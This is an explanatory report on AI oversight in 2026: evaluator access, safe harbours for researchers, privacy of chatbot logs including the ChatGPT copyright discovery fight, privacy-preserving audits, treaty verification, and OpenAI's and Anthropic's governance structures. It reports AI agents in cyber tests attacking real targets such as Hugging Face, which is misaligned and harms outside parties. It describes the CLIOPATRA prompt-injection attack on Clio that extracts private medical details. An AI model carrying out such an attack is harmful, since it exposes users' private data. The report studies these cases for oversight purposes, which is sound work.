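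METR also restricts information internally, using six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects companies from one another as well as from thieves. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a careless remark about a launch date could reveal one company's plans to another. Even a careful evaluator may carry general know-how from one company to another without noticing. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with familiar measures such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

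Having evaluators work on site reduces the number of copies of the data, but it makes them more dependent on the company, which owns the laptops and can see which files each evaluator opens. Technical methods that let evaluators check data without seeing it may eventually help. Company staff also have to answer questions and set up secure access, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google.

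Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model with some safeguards switched off and access to the internet when the model took hostile action against a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. METR did an initial check of its own tests and found no evidence that a model had attacked anyone outside them. Evaluators have good reasons to test models without safeguards and in realistic conditions, so they can't remove this danger entirely. But they can keep such tests off the open internet unless the research question requires access, and monitor them closely when it does.

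None of these drawbacks seems large enough to justify excluding evaluators. METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface without holding its weights, so a break-in at METR would have exposed much less than one at OpenAI. Access that lets evaluators retrain a model or use it without safeguards needs stricter protection. Access to internal records needs a level of protection between these two, since a leak would hurt the company's profits more than the public.

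### Researchers nobody invited

All of these evaluators work with the company's permission. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 involved the developer, and the other three covered Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Researchers without an invitation have to use the public version of a closed model. They get black-box access at best, but they sign no special confidentiality agreement, so the company can't edit their paper.

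Outside safety researchers often need to try to get round a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of use commonly forbid. In the United States, a company could respond by suspending the researcher's account, suing for breach of contract, or trying to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that act. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it concerns security flaws, which might not include a model that flatters or deceives its users.

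A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules from being sued or having their accounts closed. A company could promise this protection, and a legislature could make it binding. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. For example, a researcher whose careless experiment damages a hospital's computers should still have to pay for the damage.

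Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers, and a jailbreak looks much the same in a company's records whoever wrote it. Asking researchers to register their projects in advance would help, but a company that approved each project could refuse those that might embarrass it. A university or a public body could keep the register instead, and the company could consult it before closing an account.

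The campaign against distillation makes such a register more urgent. A researcher who sends a model 50,000 unusual prompts from several accounts can look much like a rival trying to copy it, and American companies now share information to find and block accounts like these.

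## Personal and confidential data, and ways to check AI systems without exposing it

Companies search stored conversations between people and models for signs of misuse and distillation. Regulators and outside evaluators could also learn a great deal from these conversations. But they contain details of people's illnesses, debts and business plans, which users did not expect strangers to read.

### What usage records reveal

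Testing before release can find only the problems that somebody thought to look for, but usage records can reveal others. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic noticed the network after grouping similar conversations from many accounts, since no single conversation revealed it, and then banned the accounts. The same kind of analysis found places where the company's safety filters blocked harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

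Other harms develop too slowly or happen too rarely for an ordinary test to catch. A model might respond sensibly to a user's first question about a conspiracy but, 200 messages later, agree with the user after they have become delusional. An AI agent might delete a customer's files once in 100,000 jobs. The company's logs would contain these cases, but outsiders would mostly hear of them by chance. If six companies agreed to refuse help with a certain kind of cyberattack, their usage records would also be the best evidence of whether the refusals worked.

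### Law, promises and contracts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. The rules are stricter for data on subjects such as health, religion and politics, which people often discuss with chatbots. A legal duty to hand over data counts as a ground, so a European safety law that clearly required access would remove much of the difficulty. An order from a foreign government normally doesn't count, which makes sharing between countries harder. The regulation does not cover data that nobody can link to a person.

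The United States has no general federal privacy law, so companies' promises matter more, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio, the company's analysis tool, gives employees no access to raw conversations and never examines a particular person or customer, but that Anthropic may publish the overall patterns.

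Business customers often get stronger privacy terms. Under "zero data retention", the AI company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's answers almost immediately, so there is nothing to share with a regulator or search for misuse. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was not available to customers with this arrangement in August 2026. Anthropic said it needed to keep the data for safety work and did not train models on it. That reason is plausible, but the restriction also shows that a company with the best model can change the terms.

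Outsiders know least about how businesses use AI. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and so did a 2026 pilot for outside researchers, described below. The ChatGPT conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over also came only from consumers. This gap matters because a bank or hospital may let a model act on its own systems, where a mistake can do serious damage.

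### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers filed similar lawsuits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. The main accounts of what followed are OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* and a motion by the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026).

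| Date | Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The publishers demanded these at first, according to OpenAI |
| May 2025 | All those due for deletion | The court ordered OpenAI to keep them |
| Summer 2025 | 120 million | The publishers asked for a sample of this size, and later accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million as a first step |
| November 2025 | 20 million | The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed |
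| December 2025 | 20 million | OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions |
| January 2026 | 20 million | A district judge upheld the order, and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions |
| March 2026 | 88 million | The court ordered OpenAI to hand over more logs |

In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep users' conversations, even when a user or a privacy law required it to delete them. OpenAI opposed the order and says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

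The publishers needed a large sample because they were looking for something rare. If ChatGPT reproduced a publisher's article once in a million conversations, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples, while 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024.

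OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Other conversations might also help to show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the data.

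OpenAI compared the demand to making Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, which quotes the comparison, notes that OpenAI might have avoided the problem by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy claim than people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

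The 19 billion redactions averaged nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a more readable version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported the order for another 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

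In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations and misleading the court about its ability to search them. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November the court had still not decided whether the training was fair use. The publishers have the logs, but nearly three years after the first lawsuit nobody has published a reliable figure for how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

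### When privacy is a real obstacle

A conversation can still identify the user after names are removed. OpenAI (2025) told the court that its process took out names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove facts that are private without identifying anyone. If a user wrote that they were the only vet in a small town and were suing their brother over the family farm, any neighbour who read it would know who they were. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had protected this kind of information when OpenAI asked for the Times's chat logs. Privacy was therefore a serious objection to handing over whole conversations.

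Protecting users' privacy explains less of OpenAI's conduct if the publishers' account is right. The News Plaintiffs say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already collected 78 million conversations and removed the identifying details for its own research, but it told the court that preparing 20 million would be slow and expensive. They say it also searched one set of logs for examples in the Times's complaint when doing so helped its defence. Even the second version of the sample hid the publishers' names and web domains, which protects no user's privacy, though a redaction tool that removed too much could have done that by accident. OpenAI has argued that the 78 million conversations were not a representative sample, and in May 2026 it said the publishers had been able to inspect them for over a year.

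Companies also disagree about what privacy requires. Anthropic agreed to hand over five million conversations in its own copyright case, but OpenAI says that decision set no precedent. Tamkin and colleagues list competition among the reasons for not releasing usage data, so a company that cites only privacy may have competitive reasons too.

A regulator can test a privacy objection by asking for something less intrusive. For example, to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, an auditor could read 1,000 random conversations on the company's premises and get within about three percentage points of the true rate. A company that also refuses this, or won't even give totals, is probably protecting something other than its users. A company may instead offer, as OpenAI did, to search the conversations itself and report the result. This protects users well, but outsiders have to trust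 that the company searched properly.

### Unpublished research and customers' secrets

Scientists and businesses also enter confidential work into AI systems, and two disputes in September 2026 concerned what happens to it afterwards. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

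The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not open them.

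Neither dispute has produced public evidence of copying, and researchers often reach the same result independently. The denials are also hard to check. An idea could pass from a user to a company because an employee reads a transcript, because the company trains a model on it, or because somebody hears about the idea from a colleague. Access logs would help to rule out an employee reading the transcript, and a search of the training data would help to rule out training on it, but outsiders can't do either check, and no technical method can rule out word of mouth.

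Businesses have a similar worry on a larger scale. Dinneen and Vagle fear that AI companies will use customers' data to learn how to compete with those customers. For example, a law firm that drafts every contract with an AI model gives the model's supplier a detailed record of how the firm works. They say it is unclear whether any AI company does this, but argue that the companies have an incentive to, because they need new markets to justify their valuations.

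OpenAI's business contract bars it from using customers' content to "develop or improve" its services without their agreement, and Anthropic's bars it from training models on such content. According to Dinneen and Vagle, neither contract clearly covers summaries or statistics that the company derives from a customer's conversations, and Anthropic's ban on training may not cover using the content to design tests. They recommend contracts that list what the supplier may do and forbid everything else. Better wording would help in court, but a customer would still struggle to discover a breach.

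### Four ways to check without reading everything

Each of the following methods lets someone answer a question about private data without seeing all of it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What outsiders have to trust | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated analysis | Raw conversations | Descriptions of groups of conversations, with their sizes | The company, and the models that read the conversations | In regular use |
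| Differential privacy | Raw records | Totals or summaries with random noise added | Whoever holds the records and adds the noise | Established for statistics, experimental for conversations |
| Secure enclave | One side's model or records and the other side's test | Only the result both sides agreed to release | The chip maker, the program and the physical security of the site | On sale, with known weaknesses |
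| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret data and a claim about them | A proof that the claim is true | The mathematics and the software | Practical for small calculations, too slow for training a frontier model |

### Aggregated analysis: Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without employees reading them. The process has five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
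2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or users.
4. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A third check, also by a model, removes descriptions that still contain private information.

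Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not a good reason to skip this kind of analysis. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers from METR, Stanford and Oxford asked their own questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May through Clio's clusters and totals. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. METR's preliminary results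 suggest that newer models save programmers considerably more time than older ones.

The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but Anthropic chose what data to share. It removed or altered less than 5% of the material in each study, mainly descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. Publishing these descriptions would have helped other people get round the safeguards too, although a safety regulator would want to see them before the rest of the material. The pilot was also slow. It began in February, and when Anthropic reported on it in August, two of the three groups were still writing up their results.

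Mistakes were hard to spot because nobody could read the conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault even where there is none. Anthropic withdrew the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because poor wording had probably produced misleading clusters. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company gave them a fair sample. Aggregated analysis is therefore a poor way to catch a company that is cheating, though it works well for learning from one that wants to cooperate.

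### An attack on Clio

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions, and an attacker can give them different ones. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) invented patients who had told a chatbot their age, sex, symptoms and illness. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. The attacker wrote fake conversations with the same details so that Clio would group them with the patient's. Hidden in these conversations were instructions telling the models to reveal the illness. If Clio required at least 50 conversations in a cluster, the attacker planted 49, and the patient's conversation brought the total to 50.

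Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with no real patients. It revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases, and when it gave an answer, the answer was almost always right. Fewer patients were vulnerable as the number of conversations grew to 100,000.

Anthropic had hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's results. In two weeks, the specialists could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not test attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an outsider would not know the dates or the question in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers who design a study, or their acquaintances, might know both.

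Random sampling is a stronger defence than secrecy about dates. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, a particular conversation has only a 0.1% chance of being included, however many fakes the attacker plants. The risk is greater when a company analyses all its traffic and publishes the results, or when a user has many conversations about the same illness.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that a published result would have been almost as likely without any one record. Formally, take two sets of records, *x* and *x′*, that differ by one record. A method *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results *E*,

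Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* means more privacy, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure.

Suppose 120 conversations in a company's records concern a certain poison. The company adds random noise, typically about 10 in either direction, and publishes 127. This amount of noise corresponds to an *ε* of 0.1 and a *δ* of zero. A snoop who thought there was a 50% chance that one of the conversations was their neighbour's can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. A regulator can still learn that there were over 100 such conversations and not thousands.

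However, privacy loss accumulates. If the company publishes ten such totals from the same records, *ε* can reach 1, and the snoop's estimate could rise to 73%. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so if the neighbour had 50 conversations about the poison, *ε* for that person is 5 and the estimate could reach 99%. A company can protect whole users by adding more noise, but that would make rare events even harder to detect, and a safety regulator may care about those most. If only three people had asked for help with a weapon, noise of 10 would already conceal them.

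The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. It is harder to apply to conversations because the result is text. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, is a version of Clio with a formal privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it forms clusters and measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of several conversations, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it can't leak them. But the list has only around 200 keywords and may not include one for a new kind of misuse, which Clio was partly built to find. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, not to all of a user's conversations together.

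### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Suppose a regulator wants to test a company's model for biological weapons skills, but the test questions and the model's weights are both secret. The two sides first agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. The chip then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that it is running exactly this program. Each side checks the attestation and then sends in its secret in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's.

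Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, who controls the signing keys, and they have to check the program carefully. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since its H100 generation. The non-profit OpenMined has tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. But in 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a company testing its own model in its own data centre would have. For a serious dispute, the chips should be somewhere neither side controls alone.

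The company could also load a safer model into the enclave than the one it sells. To guard against this, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The enclave can check that the model being tested matches the fingerprint, and inspectors can check the machines that serve customers in the same way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An AI company could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights. When an evaluator sends a question, the company would return the model's answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The evaluator could check the proof on an ordinary computer and would learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. The evaluator would have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the company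 or the chip.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which takes about a second to run without a proof. Leading models are much larger, and proving a whole training run is far from feasible. Spot checks would reduce the computation needed. Suppose a company secretly switches models for 1% of its answers. If it must first publish fingerprints of all its answers, and an evaluator then demands proofs for 300 chosen at random, there is a 95% chance of catching at least one switch.

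Fingerprints could also help with disputes like the one over the enzyme system. If Anthropic had deposited a fingerprint of Claude's training data before the announcement, it could later prove that the data did not include the Copenhagen team's text, without revealing the rest of the data. A fingerprint made after the accusation would not be convincing. The proof also would not rule out that the data included a paraphrase, or that an employee had read the transcript. Companies could start depositing fingerprints now at almost no cost.

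A proof also shows only that a particular calculation took place, not that the model is safe or that the company has no other model at an undisclosed site.

### Checking agreements between states

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, each would want to check the other's compliance without revealing its own weights, data or methods.

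Inspectors would start by counting chips, which reveals little about any company's methods. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. A large data centre uses as much power as a city, so satellites and electricity records can help to find it.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of every training run. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random selection of chips and ask the developer to account for them. They then repeat short parts of the training to check that the developer's record is genuine. If a secret run used 5% of a country's declared chips, inspecting 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

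Repeating part of a training run requires the weights and data, which no country would give to a rival's inspectors. The two countries could instead repeat it on sealed computers at a jointly guarded site, with a program that releases only "match" or "no match". Neither would trust computers built by the other. Arms control experts partly solve this problem by having one side supply several identical machines and the other pick some at random to take apart. Both sides then use the rest. But a hidden flaw in a modern chip is much harder to find than one in a camera or a seal.

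Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to do this. The owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the image that a genuine warhead should produce. When inspectors scan a genuine warhead, the two images cancel out and leave a blank, while a fake leaves a visible difference. Researchers have since demonstrated the principle with harmless metal objects, but no treaty uses it.

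The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more practical precedent because it covers private companies with trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, a site may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It must still make every reasonable effort to convince inspectors that it is complying. An AI treaty could similarly let a company hide its training methods as long as inspectors could get a yes or no answer to the agreed question.

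However, a limit on training is becoming harder to define. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of tasks and rewarding success, and most of that work looks like serving customers. Inspectors who can't see the content may not be able to tell training from customer use. They could require the developer to account for a random sample of all its computing, but the sample would include customers' conversations, which raises the privacy problem again. Here too, the sealed computers could reveal only whether the work matched the developer's declaration.

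Methods that run on declared chips cannot detect secret data centres, so governments would have to rely on chip sales records, satellites, spies and whistleblowers to find them. A first agreement could therefore start with registers of chips and large data centres, which need no new cryptography, while engineers from both countries jointly build the sealed computers and test their security by attacking them.

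## Company structures meant to limit the profit motive

Inspectors and evaluators can check what an AI company does, but they don't change its owners' financial incentives. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to weaken those incentives by giving some control over each company to people with no stake in its profits.

### What owners can demand

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, vote on mergers and can sue directors who act against their interests. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, whose courts rarely interfere with everyday business decisions. The board of an AI company registered there could therefore delay a new model for six months if it believed an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay.

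Directors have less freedom when they sell the company, because Delaware courts then generally expect them to get the best price. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains why some companies choose a different legal form by quoting Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unsuitable to run a public forum, refusing such a high offer would have breached their duties to shareholders. An AI company's directors could face the same problem if a careless rival offered enough money.

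A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation.

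The public can't sue to enforce this duty. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. They would also struggle to win, since courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it can choose its own measures of success.

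A public benefit corporation can give up that status if its board and a majority of the shareholders' votes approve. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by 2024.

Few listed companies have tried this form, and the Associated Press article on ABC News names only much smaller ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The form helps protect directors from lawsuits if they give up profit for safety, but it hardly ever forces them to do so. No public case shows that it has changed an AI company's decision about safety, sharing or pace.

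### OpenAI's nonprofit and its promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It needed more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a business that the nonprofit's board controlled. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It doesn't say who would judge those odds, or whether assisting a rival means sending it engineers, computing power or model weights. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, even though Anthropic and Google are now close competitors.

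OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power over the business in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

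Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who can overrule investors may damage the mission they are supposed to protect. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board to guard the company's social mission. In 2021 that board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the board had tried to prevent.

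Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Two cases are little evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's board weakened its own position by explaining so little in public. Still, Altman's firing showed that a board with full legal control can lose to employees who can take their skills elsewhere.

### The 2025 restructuring

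In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares that were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI argued that the change kept the nonprofit in control and gave it far more money to spend on its mission.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 commitments. These are the most relevant to safety:

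- the Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits;
- the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release;
- the corporation gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs;
- the corporation reports publicly on its mission at least once a year.

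Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September.

| Rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can appoint directors; the committee can delay models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; annual training for directors on both boards |
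| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the Foundation enough resources; having a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The annual report; a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board |

The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its power to approve or refuse the corporation's actions, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

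The best evidence that the committee has changed a decision comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. No other part of these structures is publicly known to have achieved as much. But Kolter didn't give enough detail for outsiders to tell how long the delays lasted or what they prevented.

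The Hugging Face incident is less encouraging. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to their cyber tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Its models then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were responsible. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

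OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some training, partly because its next model, Astra, might have dangerous cyber abilities. This was a real decision to slow down, but it came after an accident, and the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

Not For Private Gain casts doubt on the committee's ability to supervise a company of OpenAI's size, because all its members are part-time directors and it has no known staff of its own. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the corporation's board when the review appeared. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with the commitments, which made the Foundation responsible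 for overseeing safety.

The review also found that OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The older one, which the company uses to decide on releases, covers internal models and commits it to stop development at certain levels of danger. The newer one, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, is narrower and omits that commitment. Since California penalises companies that break the framework they file, OpenAI had a reason to promise less in that document.

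### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a growing say over its board. Its share sale in November 2026 added a second centre of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
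|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

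The trustees have no shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic says it pays them only for their service. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

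The trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, but it has no role in daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Its influence also depends on filling its seats. In April 2026 Anthropic announced, in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of these directors resigned the next month. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had not replaced him by October. That left three trust-appointed directors out of six, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

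Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a rule that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. But Fried thought the shareholders' power made the trust workable, because trustees who might lose their authority would avoid extreme decisions.

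Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. This protects the trust from outside investors, but not from the founders it is supposed to check.

The founders' control has limits too. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the trust would still choose most directors, but public shareholders would have much more power over everything else.

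The trust has not publicly blocked or delayed a release. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to around 40 organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company gave up sales by doing so, which makes it a good example of putting safety before immediate revenue. The trustees may have encouraged the decision, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic would have done otherwise without them. According to loops, the trust is also entitled to notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model, which could matter if Anthropic shared its weights with a rival or a government.

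### How finance presses on both structures

Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offering price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors who pay that much expect very large profits.

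| Anthropic's finances in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether the company can pay its bills. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September.

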